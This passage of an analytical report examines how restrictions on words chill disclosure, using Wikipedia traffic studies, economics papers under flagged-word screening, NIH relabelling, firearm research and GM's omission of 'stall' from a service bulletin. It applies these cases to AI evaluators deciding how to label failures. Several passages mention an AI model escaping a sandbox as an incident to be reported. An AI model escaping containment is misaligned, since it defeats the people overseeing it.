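| Penney | Uncertainty about what is acceptable | Help somewhat, unless the rule singles people out |
| Rosen and Tesser | The discomfort of bringing bad news | Nothing |
| Morrison and Milliken | The belief that speaking up is futile or dangerous | Little, unless managers also act on reports |
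| Detert and Edmondson | Unspoken rules learned over a career | Little at first |

Penney thinks that narrowly drafted laws chill speech less because they leave less uncertainty. But he also expects a clear instruction to chill speech more when it is addressed to a particular person. In a survey he published in 2017, he asked people how they would respond to a new law on online speech, to surveillance, and to a legal threat sent to them personally. The personal threat had the most effect on what they said they would do, and the law had the least.

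Penney drew a curve through these results to predict chilling elsewhere. The order of the three scenarios is informative, but the shape of the curve is not, because a curve of that type can fit any three group averages. The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often get wrong.

If the survey is roughly right, a government-wide order to change a word should chill disclosure less than a manager's email asking one evaluator why she used the old one. By the same reasoning, telling all staff that "loss of control" is still acceptable might reassure them, but telling only the person who had just used the phrase would probably alarm her.

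### Wikipedia after the surveillance revelations

Schauer thought the behavioural assumptions behind the idea of chilling were "most likely unprovable". To test them, researchers have to measure what people would have said or done if nothing had deterred them. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) got around this by using Wikipedia's traffic records. In June 2013, newspapers published Edward Snowden's leaks about mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. If the news frightened people, they should have started avoiding articles that might look suspicious to read.

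To avoid picking the articles himself, Penney used a list of words that the Department of Homeland Security monitored on social media. He took the words listed under "terrorism", such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching English-language articles. He then counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled about 81 million.

Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19%. Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after June 2013, and the gap between them showed an immediate fall of more than 30%. But fighting between Israel and Hamas in Gaza distorted the lines, because the article on Hamas received around a million views in both November 2012 and July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. Without that article, the immediate fall was 24%. The trend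 also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

Total views of English Wikipedia fell by about 15% at the same time, so only about nine percentage points of the 24% drop were specific to the terrorism articles. That is still larger than the effect Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found in Google searches across 41 countries, where searches for terms likely to get someone into trouble with the government fell by roughly 4% after the leaks.

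Comparison groups make the finding more convincing, though less than Penney suggests. He narrowed the terrorism articles to the 30 that raised the most privacy concerns, and views of those articles fell by 26%. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges, fell by only 2%. Views of articles about domestic security agencies fell by 19% in one version of the analysis, but that drop was not statistically significant, and it shrank to 7% when Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's. The difference between the terrorism and security articles is therefore small or large depending on which version is used.

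Part of the fall might have happened anyway, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have drawn unusually many readers to articles about terrorism just before the leaks. Comparing these articles with ones about bridges would not reveal this. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly toward unlikely.

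Before Penney's study appeared, the law professors Eric Posner and David Sklansky had both questioned whether surveillance chills much, arguing that Americans were as politically active and as willing to share things online as ever. Penney replies that a chill can change what people do without stopping their activity in general. The Wikipedia figures support him, since most readers of the terrorism articles evidently kept reading.

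The figures do less to show which theory is right. There was no sign that anyone had been prosecuted for reading an encyclopedia, which counts against a narrow fear of punishment. In 2016 Penney thought people were afraid of being labelled deviant or of having their data misused later. By 2022 he was citing the same study to support conformity as the explanation, and traffic data cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Reading privately at home is also very different from signing a report at work, where the author is named and has a salary and a boss.

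### One decision in numbers

A simple model helps to show how these motives interact. Suppose someone reports a failure if

*pV* > *c* + *qL*

Here *p* is the chance that the report leads to a fix, and *V* is how much the fix is worth to her. The effort of reporting is *c*, the chance that readers treat the report as political is *q*, and what she loses if they do is *L*. The numbers below are illustrative, with *V* = 10 and *L* = 20 throughout.

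| Situation | *p* | *c* | *q* | Benefit, *pV* | Cost, *c* + *qL* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording, little pressure | 0.30 | 1 | 0.05 | 3 | 2 | She reports |
| Plain wording, more pressure | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 3 | 4 | She stays silent |
| Neutral label, more pressure | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 1.9 | She reports |

Between the first two rows, the chance of trouble rises from 5% to 15%, passing the tipping point of *q* = 0.10. Even at 15%, she could probably report without getting into trouble, but she stays silent because the possible loss is large compared with what she gains from a fix.

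The third row shows the effect of relabelling. Finding a phrase that is both safe and true, such as "containment fault", takes her more effort, and the phrase is slightly less likely to get the model fixed. But it attracts much less suspicion, so reporting is worthwhile again.

The model also predicts that relabelling starts at a lower *q* than silence would. The neutral label leaves her 0.6 ahead, which is better than plain wording once *q* passes 0.07. Between 0.07 and 0.10, she would have reported plainly if she had no milder phrase, so the euphemism gives the reader less information. Above 0.10, she reports only because the euphemism is available.

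A neutral label like "containment fault" stops being worth using if hostile readers learn what it means and the chance of trouble rises above 5%. It also isn't worth using if it is so bland that the chance of a fix drops below 19%.

Futility can silence people as well as fear. In the first row, the evaluator would stop reporting if the chance of a fix fell from 30% to just under 20%, even if reporting became no more dangerous. The chance might fall, perhaps, because her reports had started going to an office that never replied. Morrison and Milliken described this kind of futility, which an outsider could easily mistake for fear.

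The model is crude. As Penney would object, people don't think in these numbers, and someone who has absorbed a norm may never think of using the plain word. The model is more useful for working out which way a change should push people than for predicting how many will stop speaking up.

### Why vague rules can silence more than they forbid

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court considered an Alabama libel rule that made critics of officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan wrote that under such a rule people would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". They leave a margin for error, which has to be wider when the boundary is less certain.

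The reporting model shows how large the margin can get. In one example, 40 kinds of finding might annoy a political appointee, but only six would. If the evaluator had a list of the six, she would drop those and report the other 34. Without a list, each of the 40 has a 15% chance of being one of the six. That is above her tipping point, so she reports none of them, and the vague rule suppresses 34 findings that nobody objected to.

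But vagueness doesn't always have this effect. If the same six were hidden among 100 kinds of finding, the chance for each would be 6%, and she would report all 100, including the six. Similarly, Penney cites research in which a law that was too unclear gave people less guidance about how to act. A vague threat probably does the most damage when people know roughly which subject is sensitive but can't tell where it ends. President Trump's remark about people who still say "artificial intelligence" is this kind of threat for anyone who writes about AI risk.

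Mistaken fears can also last a long time. People usually find out that a phrase is safe when somebody uses it and nothing happens. If everyone avoids the phrase, nobody finds out that it is safe, and the silence looks like proof that the danger was real.

In *Baggett v. Bullitt*, also in 1964, the Supreme Court struck down vague loyalty oaths for Washington state employees. Middle Tennessee State University's online encyclopedia of free speech law counts the case among those that developed the idea of chilling. The Court reasoned that people who took the oath seriously could protect their jobs only by keeping to conduct that was unquestionably safe. The burden fell on conscientious employees, since careless ones could sign the oath and forget about it. Conscientious people are also the ones most wanted for testing AI models.

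### What happens on the way up

An evaluator's report usually has to pass through several people before it reaches anyone with the power to act, and the losses compound at each step, as they do for reports to an incident database. If four levels each pass on 80% of the reports they receive, 41% reach the top. If each level passes on only 60%, 13% do.

The same arithmetic applies to wording. If all four levels forward every report but each softens one in five, only 41% of the reports reach the top official in their original wording. Because she still receives every report, she would have no reason to think anything was missing.

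These figures assume that each level decides independently. If all four managers object to the same reports, any report that gets past the first will get past the rest, and 60% arrive instead of 13%. Adding a second, independent chain that also delivers 13% raises the chance that a report gets through to 24%. This is one argument for letting staff report directly to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, although doing so breaks the unspoken rule against going over the boss's head.

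### Does professional duty outweigh the cost?

One objection is that finding failures is a tester's professional duty, and many testers chose the job because they worry about what AI could do. The model can include this as an extra term, *D*, for what a person gains by doing her duty or loses in self-respect by failing to. In the second row of the table, where the tester stayed silent, the cost was only 1 more than the benefit. Any *D* greater than 1 would make her report, so a fairly ordinary sense of duty could offset quite a lot of political pressure.

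However, she can satisfy a duty to report with either wording. If *D* is 2, plain wording leaves her 1 ahead and the neutral label leaves her 2.6 ahead, so she files the report but still picks the label. She would write "loss of control" only if she also felt a separate duty to describe the failure exactly, worth more than 1.6. Some scientists clearly do feel that duty. But a careful tester may also choose the milder phrase out of conscience, because she honestly doubts that one strange run amounts to a loss of control.

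The evidence that a sense of duty gets people to speak up is mixed. Some of the employees in the 2003 interviews had kept quiet about ethical problems, and doctors and nurses leave many errors unreported despite their clear duty to patients. But former CAISSI officials have spoken to reporters about the pressure on the centre, and they had little to gain from it.

A sense of duty should lead to reporting most reliably when the stakes are highest. If the evaluator believed that a failure could kill people, *V* might be 100 instead of 10. The benefit of reporting would then be 30 and the downside 4, so no plausible amount of awkwardness would stop her. In this model, pressure on words mostly suppresses reports of smaller or more ambiguous failures, such as an escape that hurt nobody and happened only once.

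## What happened to research when governments restricted words?

If the reporting model is right, people will switch to a milder word before they give up a subject. Research is a good test of this because governments have restricted researchers' vocabulary several times, and papers and grants leave dated public records. In some cases the subject survived under another name, but in one it shrank for about a decade.

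### Economists and the flagged words

In early 2025, US federal agencies began screening grants and documents for words associated with causes that the new administration opposed. The New York Times collected 174 of them, including "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis", but also "status", "barrier" and "political". The White House said it had not created a list of banned words and was leaving agencies to interpret the president's orders (NPR, 2025). Researchers who used a listed word did not automatically lose their grants. By January 2026, though, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder of university research, had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants.

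Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, looked for an effect on economists. Economists usually post working papers before peer review, so the date on a paper is close to when it was finished. The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered 14,412 papers that one American and one European research network released between January 2020 and December 2025. The government had no direct control over the content of these papers, even when it had helped fund them.

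Many of the listed words have politically neutral uses in economics. "Equity" can mean shares in a company, and "bias" is often a statistical problem. The researchers therefore had a language model judge how each abstract used each listed word. They counted a use as sensitive if it concerned gender, race or the environment, and found at least one in 13.8% of the papers. They then divided American universities by the share of their research spending that came from the NSF, treating those above the median as having more to lose.

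### How the comparison works

Economists call the method difference-in-differences. It takes three steps, shown here with made-up shares:

1. Work out how much the share of sensitive papers changed at the more dependent universities. If it went from 17% before 2025 to 11% afterwards, it fell by 6 points.
2. Do the same for the less dependent universities. If their share went from 14% to 15.5%, it rose by 1.5 points.
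3. Subtract the second change from the first: −6 − 1.5 = −7.5 points.

The estimate is (*H*₂ − *H*₁) − (*L*₂ − *L*₁), where *H* and *L* are the shares at more and less dependent universities, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Permanent differences between the groups cancel out, as does anything that moves both groups equally, such as a general loss of interest in gender research. The estimate would still include the effect of anything else that hit only the more dependent universities in 2025.

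The method assumes that the two shares would have moved in parallel if the government had done nothing. Nobody can observe that, but the researchers checked the gap between the groups and found no trend from 2020 to 2024.

The estimate in the first version was a fall of 7.5 percentage points (*p* = 0.003). If the policy had made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about three times in a thousand. The drop was large, since about 15% of papers from the more dependent universities contained a sensitive use over the whole period. The researchers also compared each economist's later papers with their earlier ones, in case different people had started publishing. This comparison showed a fall of 4.6 points, but the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.059).

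The main result barely changed when papers that acknowledged NSF money were left out, so the economists were apparently responding to more than the terms of their own grants. Neither the length of papers nor the number per author changed detectably, which counts against the idea that economists were cutting whole sections or holding back finished work.

They also ran two placebo tests, repeating the calculation on groups where they expected no effect. One compared less dependent American universities with British universities that relied less on government research councils. The other compared British universities that relied more on the councils with those that relied less. Neither test found a significant change. The all-British test is not very reassuring, however, because it had only 1,162 papers. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 17, so it could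 have missed an effect as big as the American one.

### A larger sample and a smaller effect

In November 2026, Rohner and colleagues released a revision that covered almost twice as many papers, half of them from an open repository where anyone in the field can post. They also measured dependence on all federal money instead of just NSF money. The estimated fall was about two-thirds smaller in the revision.

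| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample | 14,412 | 28,081 |
| Last month covered | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Papers from more dependent universities | 1,623 | 7,621 |
| Fall in sensitive uses | 7.5 points (*p* = 0.003) | 2.5 points (*p* = 0.052) |
| Fall within authors, by the author's own university | 4.6 points (*p* = 0.059) | 1.2 points (*p* = 0.22) |
| Fall within authors, by where at least half the paper's authors work | Not reported | 2.7 points (*p* = 0.047) |

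The revision changed several other things, including the language model and the statistical controls, so it is hard to say which change mattered. The larger version is better evidence because the first estimate used 1,623 papers spread over six years, and small samples often produce exaggerated effects.

The fall was probably real. A simpler calculation that pools the years puts it at 2.7 percentage points (*p* = 0.025). The researchers also ran 100,000 random reshuffles of which universities counted as dependent, and only about 4.5% produced a gap as large as the real one. But a fall of two or three papers in a hundred is much smaller than the February abstract implied when it described "scholars responding strongly to political pressure".

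Both versions measure only how much more the exposed universities changed than the others. If every economist in America had become more cautious by the same amount, the estimate would be zero. The revision offers some evidence against such a nationwide shift, since papers from the less dependent American universities did not change relative to British ones.

The February sample was also elite. Nearly every paper had at least one author in a prestigious network, and such people can often find work abroad if American funding runs out. Adding papers from the open repository makes the sample less elite, but it still includes only economics papers.

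### New words or new subjects?

Economists kept writing about the subject, and the number of papers with sensitive uses rose in 2024 and 2025, to more than 500 a year. It is harder to tell whether the economists who pulled back had changed topics or only their wording.

Economists seem to have kept studying the environment but changed the words they used. The flagged list covered environmental research badly, and only 25% of papers about the environment used a listed word for it before 2025. The list included "pollution" and "clean energy" but not "climate change" or "net zero", so an economist could replace "clean energy" with "net zero" and continue the same research. When Rohner and colleagues used a language model to classify each paper's topic without reference to the list, they found almost no relative change in environmental research at the more dependent universities, while the use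 of listed environmental words fell by 1.0 point (*p* = 0.061).

This was harder with gender and race, where 85% of papers on the topic used a listed word. It is difficult to write about the pay gap between men and women without using "women" or "gender", so a fall in the use of listed words looks the same in the data as a fall in research on the topic. About half of the overall decline came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, but the estimate for those papers alone was too imprecise to rule out chance.

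In the February version, the drop was already 10.8 points in the first half of 2025. Economists spend years on a paper, so hardly any of this drop can reflect new choices of topic. They must have been editing abstracts or choosing which finished papers to post. In the revision, the decline grows from 2025 to 2026, as one would expect if economists were also starting to change topics.

The results for full papers are weaker than those for abstracts. In the February version, most were indistinguishable from chance, and in the revision, a decline in listed words appears only among the 10% of papers that use them most densely. Researchers may have toned down the abstract, which more people read, and left the rest alone. But a small change is also harder to detect in a full paper, which contains dozens of listed words, than in an abstract, which contains only about one.

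*A natural experiment in economics* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, accepts that some of the change is a response to a threat, but also sees a lot of "removing incentives for pandering". If economists had been adding fashionable words to please earlier funders, some of the 2025 decline in those words was a return to plainer writing.

The data cannot settle this, because they do not show how many of the words were sincere. Some evidence from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suggests that fashion influenced word choice. The share of new NIH awards containing a term that the agency now screens for rose from 6.4% in 2015 to 15.8% in 2024, and it rose even among the same lead investigators. Part of what looks like a chill in 2025 may therefore be researchers switching from one set of expected words to another.

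### What scientists say they changed

Researchers have also asked scientists why words disappeared, because the texts alone don't show the reason. The best-known case began in 2003, when members of Congress challenged NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour and a list of more than 250 grants reached the agency. NIH reviewed all the grants, defended them and cancelled none.

For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and surveyed 82. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grants, and a quarter said they had dropped entire topics. Four had moved to more secure jobs. Nobody lost a grant, so this was a chilling effect in the strict sense. Critics had singled out these scientists' own projects, and Penney expects personal threats like this to chill people most.

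A more recent survey found a similar order. The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, by Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson, describes answers from 280 scientists at 131 universities, in fields that included computer science. They were asked what they had done since January 2025 out of concern for their work or careers:

- Over half had reviewed or adjusted keywords in research proposals.
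- Almost half had reframed research topics.
- 43% had cautioned students or collaborators to be careful what they said in public.
- More than a third had abandoned plans on at least one topic.

In both surveys, more people changed their words than gave up a subject, as the reporting model would predict. But a quarter or a third is still a large share to give up a subject. The first figure in the newer survey probably overstates relabelling, because it would also include people who checked their keywords and left them alone. The warnings to students may matter more in the long run, because a student who hears one learns to avoid a topic without ever having had trouble over it.

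The American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2025) is larger but a less reliable guide to how common the problem is. In summer 2025, scientific societies sent a questionnaire to 35,166 members in ecology, evolution and marine science. Of the 1,392 people included in the analysis, 48% reported a chilling effect on free speech. Only about 5% of those invited replied, and people with a grievance were presumably more likely to reply.

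The written answers are more useful because they show how far caution spread beyond the official targets. One respondent who studies biodiversity was advised to cut the word "diverse" from a proposal, and another had to remove DEI language from an abstract about aggression in fish.

Scientists also had penalties to consider. Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency put 139 employees on leave days after they signed a public letter of dissent in 2025, and later dismissed at least eight signatories. The agency said it had acted after a thorough internal investigation and that the letter misled the public. Openly attacking the administration's policies, as those employees did, is very different from writing "climate change" in a grant summary, but the penalties may still worry colleagues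 deciding how to word a report.

Such caution can also develop without instruction. Scientific American's *Government Scientists Are Censoring Themselves* describes a 2018 survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which federal scientists reported leaving out work on climate change without being ordered to.

### Climate research under other names

In March 2025, managers at the Agriculture Department's research service told staff not to submit agreements or contracts containing any term from a list of more than 100 words and phrases. Grist, a news site that covers climate change, found that about a third of the terms concerned the climate. The list also included "diesel", "runoff" and "safe drinking water", which are hard to avoid in agricultural science. Staff replaced "climate change" with "elevated temperatures", "soil health" and "extreme weather".

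Some of these changes went beyond vocabulary. Ethan Roberts, who leads a union at one of the service's laboratories, explained how a study of weather and soybean disease could get through. A scientist writes that the disease does certain things under certain conditions, rather than that those conditions cause it. The measurements could be identical, but the new wording moves attention away from the climate, much as "containment fault" moves it away from the AI model.

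Grist counted 889 National Science Foundation (NSF) grants whose titles or abstracts mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and 148 in 2025, a fall of 83%, although the article gives 77%. Because the count covers only approved grants, the fall reflects both officials funding less climate research and applicants avoiding the phrase. Mentions of "extreme weather" rose over the same period, which suggests that relabelling explains part of the fall, but the counts do not show how much.

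Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, told Grist that proposals obviously about climate change "get through with no problem" if they never use the phrase. He also said that his team's NSF proposal in late 2024 included a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers because the funder expected one. Officials who reviewed it a few months later liked the project but wanted the line removed and an assurance that the team would talk to "all American farmers". The team agreed and received the funding.

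A label from an earlier administration could also get a project cancelled. A scientist at the Agriculture Department said officials had ended a project on growing plants without soil because its records carried the code "CC", for climate change. According to the scientist, the work had little to do with the climate and had been given the code only to satisfy the Biden administration. So the words used to describe research were already an unreliable guide to its content before 2025, and the new restrictions made them less reliable.

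### What relabelling costs a later reader

Relabelling research can benefit the people doing it, but much of the harm falls on others who later try to find the work. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured part of this harm at NIH, which reports its spending in more than 300 categories. Software assigns the categories based on the text of each award.

In March 2025, NIH told its staff to have "the DEI language removed" from awards that contained such language but did not support DEI activities. Researchers who complied were obeying a terminology ban, so this is not purely a chilling effect. It is still an unusually clear test of how the research record changes when funded projects continue under different wording.

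Xie and colleagues followed continuing projects in the category for minority health research. The public summary stayed the same for 778 projects, and 773 of them were still in the category a year later. For another 281 projects, the new summary no longer named any racial or ethnic group, and only 44 of them stayed in the category. A search by category would now miss the other 237, although NIH was still funding all 281.

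The software might have been correcting old mistakes, so reviewers who didn't know which projects had lost the category examined a random 50 that had. They judged that 42 of these had met the definition in 2024. Reviewers also compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named the group. Only the wording had changed in 20 of them, while 49 also had different stated aims, such as what the project would measure or whom it would treat.

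It is less clear whether the research itself changed. Clinical trial records changed less than the summaries did. When the summary had dropped a group's name, 4.5% of linked trials ended early or stopped, compared with 2.5% when the summary was unchanged, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among trials whose entry criteria had named the group, 15.6% stopped naming it when the summary had dropped the name, compared with 4.8% when the summary was unchanged, but the 15.6% figure is based on only 45 trial links.

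Official funding statistics now mix cuts with relabelling. NIH's published total for minority health research fell from $2.61 billion to $1.94 billion in one year. Among the awards that Xie and colleagues could trace, about a fifth of the net fall came from continuing projects that stopped naming minority groups and were no longer counted in the category. Most of the rest came from awards that left the data and were not fully replaced by new ones. The published totals alone don't show how much each contributed. The scientists Kempner studied caused a similar problem after 2003 when they deleted sensitive words, so keyword searches could no longer show whether funding for their subjects had fallen.

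Researchers have also been slow to return to the old words. A federal court threw out the NIH directives in June 2025, yet by the end of September 2026 only 3 of 200 projects that had dropped a group's name had restored it. Austin Becker, a professor who studies how ports can withstand storms, told Grist that he changed "climate" to "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term and has "kind of just stuck with that ever since". He kept the new term throughout the Biden administration, when "climate" was welcome.

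Replacement words may not stay safe to use either. In December 2025, NIH introduced software that reportedly checks applications against at least 235 terms. According to a lawsuit cited by Xie and colleagues, the software's makers drew on words that appeared often in the grants NIH had terminated that year. If so, any euphemism common in those grants could have ended up on the software's list.

### When another word does not help

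Relabelling research protects it only if officials object to the word more than to the subject. NIH terminated awards that named sexual and gender minorities far more often than awards that named racial groups. It terminated 46.7% of the awards naming sexual and gender minorities at some point after January 2025, compared with 4.8% of all awards, though by March 2026 most of those terminations were listed as possibly reversed. Flagged vocabulary explains little of the gap. After adjusting for the number of listed words, the NIH institute and the type of award, Xie and colleagues still found a difference of 37.8 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points for awards that named Hispanic populations. They conclude that the population itself was the target, in which case rewording a grant's summary would not have prevented its termination.

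Firearm research is the longest-running example of a subject that shrank. In 1996 the Dickey Amendment, a clause in a spending bill, barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using injury-research money to "advocate or promote gun control". Research was still legal, but Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount it had been spending on firearm injuries, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, and officials treated the clause as a ban on research. By 2011 Congress had extended similar language to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

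*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that publications on gun violence then fell for about a decade, starting in the late 1990s or early 2000s. The pattern was similar in the clinical, life and social sciences. Researchers could not easily rename the work, because it is hard to describe research on gunshot wounds without mentioning guns.

Lost funding explains much of this case, which people often cite as proof of a chilling effect. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* notes that the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, kept funding firearm studies throughout. Researchers with a willing funder could still do the work, although that agency was more interested in policing and deterrence than in public health.

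Later events also suggest that lack of money was the main obstacle. In 2013 President Obama sent the health agencies a memorandum saying that the amendment did not prohibit research. If the main obstacle had been fear of breaking the rule, the memorandum should have helped a great deal. But *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, written a few years later, counts only three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury since then. Research recovered substantially once Congress supported it too. Between 2020 and 2022 the CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million for it, according to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*.

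Still, the effect of losing the money is hard to separate from the chilling effect, because the budget cut made the clause frightening. A cut of exactly that size let officials guess what Congress might do if they read the clause narrowly and continued the research. A presidential memorandum could not remove that danger while Congress controlled the budget. A written assurance to AI testers could fail for the same reason.

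The damage continued after funding returned. Researchers found that the data on gun injuries were so "disordered and highly segmented" that the data could support only narrow studies. Nobody can now collect what hospitals and police did not record properly at the time.

### Why incident reports may behave differently

Papers and grant proposals are imperfect stand-ins for reports of AI failures, mainly because authors choose their topics, while incidents happen whether or not anyone writes about them. If an economist drops a study of the pay gap to write about interest rates, the world loses a finding she might have made, but she hasn't hidden anything she knew. An evaluator who leaves a sandbox escape out of her report is withholding something that has already happened. The count of papers on gender can also fall simply because researchers' interests have changed. The true number of AI incidents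 is unknown, so applying the economists' method to them takes extra care.

It isn't obvious whether incident reports are more or less vulnerable to pressure than academic research. An incident leaves logs and witnesses, and the law sometimes sets a deadline for reporting it, so it is harder to drop than an idea for a paper. But academics build careers on publishing, which gives them a strong reason to keep writing when a topic becomes risky. Someone who reports a failure may get nothing for it except extra work, so it could take less pressure to stop them.

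Grant proposals are a particularly bad comparison for AI safety disclosures because they are written to persuade a funder. Applicants have long borrowed the funder's language, and most would not call that censorship. An internal incident report is not written to persuade a funder, and a system card from a company that hopes to win federal contracts falls somewhere in between.

Relabelling may also do more harm in an incident report than in a research paper. A reader who finds a paper under an unfamiliar title can still work out its subject from 50 pages of methods and results, but an incident record may be a few lines long, and the label can be most of the information in it.

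The evidence also applies to some AI failures more than others. The list of flagged words the economists faced included "bias", "discrimination" and "stereotypes", which are standard terms in research on unfair AI models, but not "misalignment" or "loss of control". So a researcher reporting that a model treats job applicants differently by race is in much the same position as those economists. These studies are less relevant to an evaluator reporting that a model has escaped.

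## What happened to safety reports in other industries?

Like AI evaluators, engineers, pilots and nurses have to decide whether to report something that has already gone wrong. Their industries have long records of what people wrote down, what they left out and sometimes why. The closest match to an evaluator's choice between "loss of control" and "containment fault" is a General Motors (GM) case in which a manager kept the word "stall" out of a notice about a deadly fault.

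### A deadly fault filed as an inconvenience

In the early 2000s GM fitted several small cars, including the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock the key out of the "run" position. The engine then cut out, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbags lost power too, so they might not inflate in a crash.

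GM knew before production that the ignition switch was too weak. Its specification called for at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque to turn the key, and the switch fell short in the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002. The engineer in charge approved it anyway, writing that he was "tired of the switch from hell". GM later admitted this in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

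Drivers complained almost as soon as the cars went on sale. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries and closed it four months later without changing anything, because none of the fixes offered "an acceptable business case". GM also turned down a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

Cost could decide the matter because the engineers did not think a stall was dangerous. They treated it as a problem of "customer convenience", according to the internal investigation quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*. If they had classed it as a safety defect, GM would have had to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, within five working days.

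The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager disagreed. He thought that losing power steering and brakes was a safety problem and that GM should fix it whatever the cost. His concern was right and he raised it in the right place, but his colleagues overruled him, so GM's problem at this stage was not silence.

### The "hot" word

In February 2005, GM sent its dealers a notice about the fault that mentioned a potential "stall", according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014). Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, wrote this report of the internal investigation at GM's request.

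In December GM replaced the notice with a formal service bulletin, which also went to NHTSA. The bulletin warned that a driver could accidentally turn off the ignition, but it did not contain the word "stall". The quality manager who drafted it told Valukas that "stall" was a "hot" word, which GM generally avoided in bulletins because it might suggest that the cars needed a recall, according to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014).

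GM later admitted that it had deliberately left the word "stall" out of the bulletin. The senior manager of product investigations kept it out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, even though he knew that customers would naturally say their cars had stalled. A dealer who searched GM's bulletins for "stall" would not have found this one. The bulletin offered complaining customers a small insert that made the key harder to knock out of place, but only about 430 of them received it over the next nine years.

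In January 2008 GM gave its engineers more general advice about wording. The training slides, attached to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), list nearly 70 words and phrases to avoid. Some are melodramatic, such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque". Others are words a safety engineer can hardly do without, such as "defect", "dangerous", "failure" and "safety related". The slides also suggest replacements, and the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reprints some of them.

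| Word to avoid | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Bad | Below specification |
| Failed | A measurement, such as "visible crack 25mm long" |

Some of this advice was good. An engineer who reads that a part has a 25 mm crack learns more than one who reads that it "failed". The trainers also contrasted "unbelievable engineering screw up" with a precise account of windscreen wipers that ran for a few seconds and then stopped for several minutes.

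But their examples of unhelpful comments also included "This is a safety and security issue" and a driver's report that something had "almost caused" an accident. The second describes a near miss, which a reader would want to know about even without measurements. "Does not perform to design" doesn't show how serious a problem is, because it applies equally to a switch that disables the airbags and a glovebox that rattles.

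The trainers were fairly open about their reasons. They showed headlines about recalls and quoted embarrassing memos from Ford and DaimlerChrysler, including one that had come out at a trial. They told staff to imagine their own words in a major newspaper.

### How much did the wording delay the recall?

GM did not recall the cars until February 2014. David Friedman, then the acting head of NHTSA, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (2014) that the training "could have compounded" GM's problems. His caution was justified. Engineers had misclassified the fault and a manager had removed "stall" from the bulletin before the 2008 training, so the slides may have reinforced these habits but cannot have started them.

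Misdiagnosis explains much more of the early delay. The engineers who studied the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would also stop working, although some of their colleagues had known since 2001 about the link between lost power and airbags. Valukas told the Senate that this misunderstanding was why committees spent so long debating the cost of a repair (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

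In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch replaced it with a stronger one but kept the same part number. GM's investigators later noticed that newer Cobalts were not having the same crashes but could not work out why. When one of them asked the engineer in 2012 whether anything relevant had changed, he said no. Their confusion lasted for years and had nothing to do with a list of forbidden words.

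People who already suspected the ignition could find GM's bulletin despite the missing word. In 2007 Indiana University researchers cited it when they suggested that the key's position had disabled the airbags in a Cobalt crash that killed two teenagers in Wisconsin. Five years later a GM electrical engineer found it soon after he and his colleagues noticed a loose switch at a salvage yard. The omission mattered more to a dealer whose customer knew only that the car had stalled.

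The effect on NHTSA is harder to judge. GM staff had argued to the agency that a stall was not always a safety defect, and the agency had agreed. But the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, pointed out that GM had recalled some sport utility vehicles for stalling alone in May 2004, after a long dispute with NHTSA. GM therefore knew from recent experience that describing a problem as stalling could lead to a recall. If the bulletin had contained the word "stall", NHTSA might have asked about the Cobalt sooner. However, NHTSA officials knew about a high number of airbag complaints in 2007 and still decided against a formal investigation.

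The original classification did more lasting damage than the missing word. GM had treated the fault as a cost issue since 2005, so staff presented it that way to the chief executive in 2009. CNN reports that the part of their presentation about the stalling covered only ways to reduce warranty costs and did not mention accidents or deaths.

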